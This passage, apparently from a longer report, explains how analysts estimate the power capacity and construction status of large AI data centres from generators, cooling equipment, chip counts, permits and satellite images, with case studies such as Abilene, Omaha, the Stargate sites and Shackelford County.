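If the Wisconsin project has a similar share of spare generators, its 117 MW of generators would support about 88 to 93 MW of total facility power, because they must power the cooling as well as the computers.

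At some AI sites, counting backup generators instead underestimates capacity. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. A likely reason is that a company training a model can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, so backing up every chip may not be worth the cost. A generator count therefore doesn't give a reliable upper or lower limit on a site's capacity.

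Permits can also cover equipment that nobody has installed. Google's campus in north-west Omaha, Nebraska, appears in state files as Westwood Solutions LLC. *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha* (Gonzalez, 2023) reports that city documents link that name to Google. The site's 2023 construction permit allowed 176 main generators. Only 81 were in place by August 2025, according to the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025). Applying the formula to the 2023 permit would have given more than twice the site's actual backup capacity.

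Permitted equipment that has not been built is still useful evidence of a company's plans. In July 2026 the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed letting the Omaha campus add 76 main generators and 24 cooling towers (*Westwood Solutions LLC*). The first two buildings have seven towers each, so 24 more could serve about three buildings of the same design.

### Measuring the cooling equipment

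Cooling equipment is often better evidence of current capacity than a permit, because an image shows what the company has installed. Epoch AI calculates power from it in three steps:

cooling capacity = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The **cooling overhead** is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power. It is greater than 1 because power supplies and lights inside the building also give off heat. It is smaller than the peak PUE, presumably because much of the power that runs the cooling equipment does not become heat inside the building.

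If an image shows 50 chillers that can each remove 2 MW of heat, their combined capacity is 100 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 would give about 91 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 would give about 127 MW of total facility power.

The capacity of a single cooling unit is the hardest number to find, because an image does not show the manufacturer's label. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted curves that relate capacity to visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate curves. At the Abilene campus in Texas, each unit is a long box with 24 fans, which identifies it as an air-cooled chiller.

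Two cooling units that look the same can remove different amounts of heat, partly because of fan speed, which a satellite image does not show. According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI uses one of the Omaha buildings to show how well its cooling model works. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. Epoch AI reports that this almost exactly matches the water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute listed in a permit document.

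To compare the two, it converts the flow of water into heat. By an industry rule of thumb, 3 gallons a minute equal one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The conversion is correct, but the flow belongs to twice as many towers. In the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's fact sheet, 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, and each cell circulates 5,160 gallons a minute. The seven towers at one building therefore circulate 72,240 gallons a minute:

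72,240 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 105.9 MW

The model's 210.5 MW is about double this. Epoch AI seems to have compared the towers at one building with the flow for both.

The permit does not completely rule out the higher figure. The rule of thumb assumes that the towers cool the water by 10 degrees Fahrenheit, and the heat they remove is proportional to that drop. If these towers cooled the water by 20 degrees, seven of them could remove about 212 MW.

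However, the backup generators suggest that the building is too small to need that much cooling. The fact sheet gives the amount of fuel they can burn but not their electrical ratings. At full load, the 81 main generators would burn fuel at a rate of about 590 MW. Large diesel generators turn roughly 40% of that into electricity, so the two buildings would have about 118 MW of backup power each. After allowing for spares at the Californian ratios, each building would need 89 to 94 MW.

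Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* also fits the lower cooling figure. It estimates that each building has 79 MW of IT power. Multiplying by 1.2, Epoch AI's usual peak PUE for Google, gives 95 MW of total facility power, very close to the estimate from the generators. By contrast, 210.5 MW of cooling would imply at least 175 MW of IT power, because the cooling overhead should not exceed the peak PUE. The commercial tracker Cleanview lists the first building at 87 MW but doesn't specify whether this is IT or total facility power.

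The mistake therefore does not seem to have inflated Epoch AI's published capacity for Omaha, but it weakens the evidence for the cooling model, because the building no longer shows that the model can predict a known cooling capacity.

### Estimating power from the number of chips

When a company discloses how many chips a building holds, Epoch AI can estimate its power without measuring any cooling equipment:

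IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

**Server power per chip** is the power of an AI server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking as well as the AI chips. **IT overhead** is a building's IT power divided by the power of its AI servers. It accounts for other computing equipment, such as the network that links the racks. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72.

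Epoch AI considers this method more trustworthy than the cooling model, but companies seldom disclose the number of chips. More often it has to work backwards:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here **server overhead** is the ratio of an AI server's power to the power of its AI chips alone. The server maker HPE rates its version of the Nvidia system at 132 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, or 1.83 kilowatts per chip. The chip uses up to 1.2 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis. Server overhead is therefore about 1.53, and multiplying it by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives a combined overhead of 1.74.

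Epoch AI also applies the combined factor of 1.74 to servers from other makers. Google and Amazon design their own chips and servers, so the true ratio at their sites could be quite different. The estimated number of chips would then be wrong even if the estimate of IT power were perfect.

The type of chip is often unknown too. In those cases Epoch AI uses its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, and assumes a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's TPU chips. To avoid circular reasoning, it leaves out ownership estimates that come from its own studies of data centres.

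### One building at Abilene

Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI. With HPE's figure for the rack, the calculation for one building runs as follows:

1. A rack draws 132 kilowatts and holds 72 chips, so server power is 1.83 kilowatts per chip.
2. The AI servers for 50,000 chips draw 91.7 MW.
3. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives 104.5 MW of IT power.
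4. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 146 MW of total facility power.

Epoch AI collected six estimates of the same building's total facility power, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The match with HPE's figure is very close, but other data sheets for the same type of rack list different figures. NVIDIA (2025) puts consumption at about 120 kilowatts in its user guide, and Supermicro gives a range of 125 to 135 kilowatts.

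| Rack power | Source | IT power | Total facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | NVIDIA | 95 MW | 133 MW |
| 125 kW | Supermicro, low end | 99 MW | 139 MW |
| 132 kW | HPE | 105 MW | 146 MW |
| 135 kW | Supermicro, high end | 107 MW | 150 MW |

NVIDIA's figure gives a lower estimate than all six of Epoch AI's. The assumed peak PUE affects the estimate even more than the choice of data sheet. With a peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the building in HPE's row would draw 125 MW, or 21 MW less.

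Company statements support an IT power of a little over 100 MW per building. Crusoe reported 103 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, which is also 103 MW each. The two statements may not be fully independent, because they may come from the same design documents.

The campus's substations provide a rougher check. They have capacities of about 200 MW and 1 GW, which together would supply an average of 150 MW to each of eight buildings. Utilities and developers often build in spare capacity, so an estimate from a substation, a power plant or cooling equipment can easily be too high. This may be why some of Epoch AI's six estimates were well above 147 MW.

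Misreading "50,000 chips" can cause a much larger error, because Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two AI chips. If Crusoe had meant 50,000 superchips, each building would hold 100,000 AI chips and draw about 293 MW. That is far above all six estimates, so Crusoe almost certainly meant 50,000 individual AI chips. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean individual AI chips when they give such numbers.

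Computing capacity is also easy to overstate, because Nvidia's data sheets often list a chip's speed "with sparsity", a technique that skips some calculations and doubles the headline figure. Most AI training does not use it, so Epoch AI halves the number. If each chip performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, 50,000 chips equal about 126,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 127,000 for the first building.

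### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has checked its cooling model against the other evidence it could find. In two cases it had a known cooling capacity to compare with, and it called its predictions "near-perfect". Omaha is probably one of the two, and if so, only one match still holds.

Other sites had a different kind of reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. The model's predictions for these sites were between 77% and 118% of the reference values.

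This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations, and a model usually fits the data used to tune it better than new data. Many of the reference values are also estimates, so they could contain some of the same errors as the model's.

Epoch AI's general margin of error is more useful for reading its database. About 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If the database lists a site at 500 MW of IT power, the true figure is probably between about 360 and 700 MW, with a one in five chance that it is outside that range.

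Errors can repeat across a campus instead of cancelling out. If eight buildings use the same chiller and the model overstates the chiller's capacity by 20%, the campus total will be 20% too high. A company's disclosure for one building can therefore improve the estimate for all of them. Oracle's statement about Abilene did not test the cooling model, because Epoch AI was already using Crusoe's figure of 103 MW.

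### Where the cooling method fails

In one known error, Epoch AI mistook the fans on a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave the building a capacity of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI considered this unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. For comparison, Epoch AI now forecasts about 2.3 GW of IT power for the entire campus.

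Evaporating water carries away a great deal of heat, so an air-cooled unit needs many more fans than a cooling tower to remove the same amount. If an analyst mistakes air-cooled units for cooling towers and applies the cooling tower curve to their fans, the estimate can be several times too high. The estimate for Fairwater was absurd enough to reveal the mistake, but the same mistake at a smaller building might produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

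Amazon's standard buildings cause the opposite problem because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, so analysts must use other evidence, such as generators, permits and company statements. Generators can help, as at the Gilroy building, where the main generators total 62.5 MW, within about 30% of the building's stated maximum demand.

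This gap matters because Amazon owns some of the largest AI data centres, including the one at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but the existing buildings will remain hard to measure from above.

An estimate can also include buildings that are not used for AI, even if it measures their capacity correctly. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its entry for Meta's Prometheus campus after an industry expert explained that one tent-like building was not for AI and that the other five were not the ones Meta had fitted with a large group of AI chips. The correction lowered the campus's forecast from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million. Ordinary data centres also have cooling units, generators and substations, so images alone may not show which buildings run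 AI.

### What the Federation of American Scientists' study adds

Epoch AI explains its calculations in detail but gives less guidance on interpreting satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists tried to fill that gap with a study that describes what each kind of equipment looks like and includes two case studies. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's database and used some of its images, so the two sources are not independent.

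One case study compared a company's announcements with images of its construction site. Khazna, a data centre developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame did not appear close to complete until around August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", as the study acknowledges, but the images give outsiders reason to question its schedule.

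The other case study examined the original Colossus site in Memphis, which is separate from Colossus 2. The local utility had labelled two substations on a satellite image and given their capacities as 8 MW and 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size as the 150 MW one, so the author estimated that it could supply about as much power. The utility had announced an additional 150 MW for the site, which supports the estimate. Epoch AI's models gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for the site, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

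Images of the Memphis site also helped people check its gas turbines against the permits. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35 turbines, while the study gives the permitted number as 15. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12. Such a count shows how many turbines were present on one day, but not how many were running.

The study did not calculate power from cooling equipment. It describes Epoch AI's results as approximations of capacity, not measurements of a site's energy use. It also suggests photographing a building before its roof goes on, because marks on the foundations might show how many rows of racks it will hold.

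### Open and commercial trackers

Anyone can download the data from Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) as a spreadsheet and reuse it with credit. Its pages on individual sites link to calculations and list many of the documents behind them, and Epoch AI publishes major corrections. An outsider can find the error in the Omaha example because Epoch AI published the tower count, the flow and the conversion, and the state published the fact sheet.

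Commercial trackers sell much of their information. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but sells its data centre model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Customers use the model for work such as forecasting, energy planning and tracking construction. Cleanview advertises access to more than 1,000 projects, about ten times as many as Epoch AI covers, and publishes short profiles of some.

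Commercial trackers such as Cleanview could be more accurate than Epoch AI, especially if they have better industry contacts or buy more images, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell. For example, Cleanview's 87 MW for the Omaha building could be a slightly higher estimate of IT power than Epoch AI's or a slightly lower estimate of total facility power. Commercial trackers are probably most useful for finding projects that Epoch AI leaves out, while Epoch AI's figures are easier to check.

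### How much Epoch AI covers

Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, based on comparing the capacity at its sites with a total from its database of chip sales. The 90% confidence interval is 30% to 79%, so the data centre database could be missing between 21% and 70% of the world's capacity.

The missing capacity probably skews towards smaller and older sites, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly includes those that began operating in 2024 or later. Many data centres below 100 MW are missing, and together they could hold a significant amount of computing capacity. Epoch AI's 46% coverage estimate is only for the world as a whole. Coverage of the United States is probably higher, because most of the sites in the database are there.

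Coverage has also risen quickly. It was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. So some of the increase in the database's total since then comes from Epoch AI finding more sites, and the total cannot show how fast the industry is growing. The history of a single site is better evidence of growth, provided the method for estimating its power stayed the same.

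Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only if construction has begun and it thinks the site has a significant chance of being finished. The database therefore usually omits campuses that have only been announced, even large ones, and most of its forecasts cover only the next two or three years.

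## Checking whether named projects are built and running

An estimate of a site's capacity needs a date, because most of the largest campuses are still partly empty. Companies also tend to announce progress on one building in words that seem to cover the whole project. An outsider has to check each building separately to find out what is running.

### What counts as evidence at each stage

| Claim | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
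|---|---|---|
| Construction has begun | Dated images of cleared land, then foundations or steel | A groundbreaking ceremony |
| The shell is finished | An image of that building with its walls and roof on | Busy construction elsewhere on the campus |
| Cooling is in place | An image of the full set of chillers or towers | A finished roof |
| The building has power | A specific statement from the utility or owner, or turbines that are running | A permit for a power plant, or a substation that looks complete |
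| The computers are running | A statement that gives the megawatts in use, backed by images | Handover of the building to the tenant |
| The site draws a certain amount of power | Meter readings or fuel records | Its installed capacity |

A groundbreaking ceremony can take place months before or after site work begins. Officials broke ground at Portsmouth in March 2026, but SB Energy was only starting to grade land there in November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* dates land clearing in Saline Township, Michigan, to 4 December 2025, about six months before Oracle and its partners held their ceremony on 1 June 2026. Cloudburst, a developer planning a 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, broke ground on a 50 MW first phase in November 2025. It hoped to open that phase by the end of 2026 but had not started on the shell by June, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

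"Delivered" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to two handovers. First, the developer hands a finished building to its tenant, who still has to install the computers. Vantage's target of late 2026 for the first Shackelford building refers to this handover. Later, the owner of the chips hands the working computers to their user. Oracle seems to use "delivered" in this second sense at Abilene, where it owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI assumes that chips Oracle has "delivered" are installed and ready to use.

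### Signs that a data centre is running

An ordinary satellite image records reflected sunlight, so an idle gas turbine looks much like a running one. A thermal camera can show which turbines are running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, used a thermal camera at the original Colossus site in Memphis and found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to work out when a data centre started operating.

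Heat from the cooling equipment is good evidence that a building has power, but weaker evidence that it is full of working chips. Before the computers arrive, developers often test the cooling with large electric heaters called load banks. Images from several dates help to rule out such a test.

Parked cars can help show whether a building is operating. In September 2025 Crusoe announced that the two-building first phase of Abilene was "live". A satellite image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment at Building 2. Epoch AI concluded that only Building 1 was fully operational, and dated full operation of Building 2 to late December.

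A rise in electricity demand across a utility's territory may support a company's claim that its site is running, but it doesn't show which site caused the rise. Campuses with their own power plants may not appear in grid figures. Many states require such plants to report their emissions each year, though, and those reports can show roughly how much fuel the plants burned.

Company statements are most useful when they give a capacity in megawatts, a date and a status such as "operating". Statements to investors deserve more weight than press releases.

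None of these signs shows how heavily the chips are used. In September 2026 Oracle told investors that "GPU utilization" was 97.9% across its fleet of GPUs, the processors used for AI, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle gave the figure alongside news about customers renewing contracts, so it probably means the share of GPUs that customers have rented, including any they leave idle.

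A data centre can also stop running without any visible change. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The Information reported the outages, and Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes them. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity correctly stayed at 206 MW throughout, because capacity measures how much power the site could draw.

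### The April 2026 audit of Stargate

On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI published a review of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme. It found more than 9 GW of planned total facility power, of which 0.6 GW was operating, all at Abilene. Builders were putting up steel and roofs at two of the other sites and working on foundations at three. At Lordstown, Ohio, they had cleared some land.

On 22 April Oracle wrote that "In Abilene, 200MW is already operational". The next day Epoch AI halved its estimate for the site, which was less than a week old, to 0.3 GW. Epoch AI had counted Buildings 3 and 4 as running because they looked complete from outside in a March image, and because a regulatory filing had given a completion date for Building 4 that had already passed. The same image showed fewer cars beside those two buildings than beside the first two, a sign that they might not be running.

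Even careful analysts with sharp images can be wrong by a factor of two about how much is running. Epoch AI's correction depended on one sentence from the company that owned the chips.

### Abilene since the audit

Epoch AI's current timeline for Abilene mixes strong and weak evidence:

| Date | Buildings | Operating IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite image and Crusoe's announcement |
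| 24 December 2025 | 1–2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, consistent with later images |
| 23 May 2026 | 1–4 | 412 MW | Finished exteriors in March, plus a month's allowance after Oracle's April post |
| 10 September 2026 | 1–6 | 618 MW | Oracle's statement to investors |
| 1 November 2026 | 1–8 | 824 MW | Extrapolation from the pace of earlier buildings |

The May date is probably a little early. Cleanview reported in June that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet online, citing a Crusoe press release. According to Constellation Research, Oracle said it delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter that ended in August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 in the earlier quarter and about 200,000 across both, enough for four buildings of 50,000 GPUs each.

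This total supports Oracle's claim to have delivered six buildings, since the first two were already full. But if the six buildings held 300,000 chips at the end of August, they held only about 169,000 at the end of May, enough to fill fewer than three and a half of them.

The November figure is weaker still. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 took seven months from that point to start running, and that Building 8 would take the same time. But its timeline now has Building 3 starting in late May, after eight months. The same reasoning would put Building 8's start in late November, or later if the May date is too early.

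All eight buildings could plausibly be running by early December, but Oracle has confirmed only six. The 824 MW listed for Abilene in Epoch AI's ranking includes an extrapolated 206 MW for the other two. The six confirmed buildings have 618 MW of IT power, which corresponds to about 865 MW of total facility power. They would draw 520 to 690 MW on average at 60 to 80% of capacity, Epoch AI's usual range.

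### OpenAI leaves the Abilene expansion

In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW and said it would put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then agreed with Crusoe to take the adjacent 900 MW site.

The two plans cover the same 900 MW, so anyone who adds OpenAI's old total to Microsoft's new one counts that capacity twice. Satellite images would not reveal the mistake, because the expansion has the same builder as the existing campus and stands beside it, so it could look like a continuation of OpenAI's project.

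A cancelled tenancy therefore does not necessarily mean a cancelled data centre. Abilene's expansion lost its tenant and found another within weeks, probably because the site already had a developer and a way to get power. It would be harder to find a new tenant for a campus with neither.

### The other six sites

None of the other sites in the audit is known to be operating. The dates below are for the most recent image of each site that Epoch AI or Cleanview has published.

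| Site | Planned IT power | What the latest image shows | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | Construction well under way, 18 October | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | Structural work on the main buildings but no completed roofs, 22 June | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | Steel and roofing on the first building, 23 March | End of 2028 |
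| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | Two buildings about half roofed, 24 July | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | Groundwork for the first building, 12 March | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 214 MW | Roofing mostly in place, 30 July | March 2027 |

The seven sites, including Abilene, have a planned 6.9 GW of IT power. Oracle's 618 MW is 9% of that, and Abilene's full 824 MW would be 12%. OpenAI's leases at Portsmouth would more than double the planned total, but no data centre building had gone up there by late November.

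The four identical completion dates suggest more precision than Epoch AI has. For the New Mexico site, Epoch AI took the end-of-2027 date in a stormwater permit and added a year because of the state of the site. In Michigan, it added a year to the date when DTE is due to supply full power. For Milam County, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* used the median time past projects took to get from land clearing to 1 GW, two to two and a half years, and then allowed for delays. These are cautious estimates for whole campuses, and individual buildings could open well before then.

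A regulatory filing indicated that SB Energy would deliver the first building at the Milam County site by October 2026. Epoch AI's latest image of the site is from March, so it can't show whether that happened. The building could be finished, but without a newer image or a company statement, its 2026 capacity should count as zero.

**Port Washington.** Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* shows land clearing in January 2026 and, by July, half-finished roofs on two buildings and about half the foundation of a third. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days for interior work, so if the two roofs were complete by autumn, the site could start operating in early 2027 at the earliest, and only if cooling and power equipment were in place.

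**Doña Ana County.** Epoch AI's date for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, is later than the one Oracle promised but earlier than the 2029 estimate from Knuhtsen and colleagues. Epoch AI bases its date mainly on construction, so it may give too little weight to the missing gas pipeline.

Epoch AI's estimate of Jupiter's size is also uncertain. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists 1,750 MW of IT power and up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. Dividing 2.45 GW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives exactly 1,750 MW, so Epoch AI probably assumed the campus could use all the fuel cells at once. If some are spares, the IT power is lower. In April, Epoch AI had projected 2.2 GW of total facility power, or about 1,570 MW of IT power.

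The **Lordstown** site may not become a large data centre. SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn are converting a former General Motors plant there to make servers and other equipment. The trade directory Baxtel reports that the plant is now expected to produce equipment, following the local ban on new data centres. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* still counted the site as a data centre in August.

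Epoch AI derived both the size and the date for Lordstown from OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that Lordstown and Milam County could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. Subtracting Milam County's 1.2 GW leaves 0.3 GW, and 18 months from the announcement is March 2027. The new roofing shows that somebody is building at Lordstown, but not whether the building is a data centre or a server factory. Rows of chillers and backup generators would be much better evidence of a data centre.

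### Nebius and DataOne in New Jersey

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing capacity, is building a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for Microsoft. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 it planned to deliver the first 50 MW in about four months, using precast walls and prefabricated equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared the two companies' promises with satellite images:

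| Promise in March 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 MW by July 2025 | DataOne moved the date to August, then delivered around October |
| 50 MW by September 2025 | Workers were still installing the second half of the chillers on 15 December, and probably finished in January or February 2026 |
| 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW had power in mid-December |

The shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September 2025 a DataOne executive said the full 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but images from that month showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. Late shipments from suppliers had already delayed the work by two months.

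The 25 MW figure for December is inferred from the number of chillers. It is a good upper limit because computers cannot run for long without cooling, but fewer computers may have been running than the chillers could cool.

Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider 10 or 11 months for the first 50 MW very fast by the industry's standards. For the rest of the campus, DataOne ordered 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian maker of ship engines, but by mid-2026 it had repeatedly failed to get an air permit for the power plant, according to Cleanview. If the plant needs the stricter federal permit, the delay could last years.

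### Core Scientific in Denton, Texas

Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, was converting a site in Denton into a data centre for CoreWeave, which rents AI computing capacity to other companies. Core Scientific said in its third-quarter 2024 results that it would start delivering capacity at CoreWeave's sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025.

A quarter later, Core Scientific planned to add 70 MW at Denton and said it had resolved permitting problems. It now promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, apparently across all the sites. Changes to Nvidia's GB200 system had also forced it to redesign some of the infrastructure. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, it blamed weather and construction for further delays and pushed deliveries towards the end of the year.

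An image from 29 October 2025 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. With two months left, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss its target, and they warned their clients before CoreWeave reported its results.

SemiAnalysis uses these two cases to advertise the tracking service it sells, so it may have picked examples that it got right. But the method is easy to repeat. An image showing no cooling equipment is better evidence of when a building will open than a company's promise to open it within weeks.

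### The pause at Fairwater

In January 2025, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, saying it was reviewing how recent changes in technology might affect the design. Work on the first phase continued. Epoch AI took the pause as a sign that the second phase would finish later than planned.

In September 2025 Microsoft announced another $4 billion for a second data centre of similar size on the Fairwater campus. Epoch AI now forecasts that Fairwater will become the largest site in its database in 2028, so the pause looks like a redesign. A single image of the idle site would have looked the same whether Microsoft was changing the plans, waiting for equipment or giving up.

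### Projects that kept to their dates

Abilene's first building was finished on schedule. A state filing had scheduled its interior work to end in September 2025, and Crusoe announced on September 30 that the first phase was live. The first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction to that announcement, the fastest that Cleanview had measured. The first building took about 16 months when counted from land clearing, as Epoch AI does.

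Crusoe started the next two buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026, but they were still offline in June. A developer's record on its first building is therefore only a rough guide to its later ones, even on the same campus with the same design.

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the best example of fast construction at a larger scale. Amazon began building at about the same time as Crusoe did in Abilene. Amazon finished the first 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. Cleanview gives no target date, so its analysis doesn't show whether the campus is on schedule.

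Cleanview also calculated that New Carlisle, Indiana, then had five times as much capacity as Abilene, Texas, but it seems to have compared New Carlisle's total facility power with Abilene's IT power. Using total facility power for both sites, New Carlisle was about three and a half times as large.

New Carlisle, which uses the grid, reached a gigawatt before Abilene, where Crusoe built a gas plant. Crusoe's chief executive put the company's costs at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for a data centre without its chips. On-site power can still save years where grid power is unavailable.

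### A checklist, applied to Shackelford County

The questions below apply to any announced data centre. The answers are for Vantage's Shackelford campus, whose gas plant received a new permit in November (Thomas 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*).

| Question | Where to look | Shackelford in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the headline number measure? | The developer's technical description | 1.4 GW of IT power, or about 2 GW for the whole facility |
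| 2. Does the developer control the land? | Deeds, leases and site plans | Vantage is already building on its 1,200-acre campus |
| 3. Where will the power come from, and is it approved? | Air permits and utility filings | VoltaGrid has a permit for 620 gas engines with 2,582 MW |
| 4. When is each building due? | Building permits and state filings | All ten have completion dates, from February 2027 to May 2028 |
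| 5. How many buildings have physical work? | Free satellite images | At least five, as of April |
| 6. Which have cooling and power equipment? | Sharper commercial images | None confirmed, and no generating equipment visible in April |
| 7. Is anything running? | Company statements, thermal images and signs of activity | No evidence of it |
| 8. Who will use it? | Company announcements and securities filings | OpenAI, on chips that Oracle will own |

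Questions 2 to 4 separate serious projects from speculative ones. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits. They also look for orders for equipment with long delivery times. Shackelford passes this test. The company Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

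The new permit matters more for the later buildings than for the first. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered 210 engines totalling 709 MW, enough to run about three buildings if no engines were kept as spares, while the new one covers the whole campus. The new permit also lowers the political risk, because Texas's governor-elect wants to pause new data centre permits but has said she cannot stop projects that already have theirs, according to Thomas. Neither permit is evidence that any engines have been installed.

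Each building should have 140 MW of IT power. Physical work has begun on five buildings, so at least 700 MW of the announced 1,400 MW is under construction. No capacity is operating. The April images showed steel on only three of the five, so a stricter analyst might count 420 MW as under construction.

The next useful check is a sharp image of Building 1 in early 2027, when construction is due to finish. If the image shows a full set of chillers and a row of gas engines, Epoch AI's estimate of operation in August 2027 will look reasonable. If it shows a roof and nothing beside it, the building will probably open later.

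## How much of the announced national total is being built

An outsider can check one campus with a few images and permits. For national totals, most people rely on firms that track hundreds of projects and sell the results. In 2026 these firms' totals differed widely, partly because some counted every announced project and others counted only those with buildings going up.

### The estimates for 2026

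The best-known estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy and infrastructure. In February it found at least 16 GW of data centres due to open worldwide in 2026, in roughly 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, although large data centres typically take 12 to 18 months to build. The firm predicted that 30 to 50% of the year's capacity would be late.

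In the spring, the Financial Times examined US projects due in 2026, using satellite analysis from SynMax, another data seller. About 40% looked likely to finish more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, public statements and interviews.

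The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW of data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2026 and found half of it under construction. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gave BloombergNEF's count of all US data centre construction, whatever the opening year. In May, Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecast how much capacity would open, using project schedules from the data company Aterio.

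| Estimate | Date | Region | Minimum project size | What counts as planned | What counts as under construction | Who sells the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | February 2026 | Worldwide | Over 50 MW, announced since January 2024 | 16 GW due in 2026 | 5 GW of that capacity | Sightline Climate |
| SynMax | Images from April 2026 | United States | Not stated | Projects due in 2026 | Visible progress on each site, with about 40% of projects likely to be over three months late | SynMax |
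| Jefferies | 2026 | United States | Not stated | 24 GW due in 2026 | 12 GW of that capacity | Jefferies |
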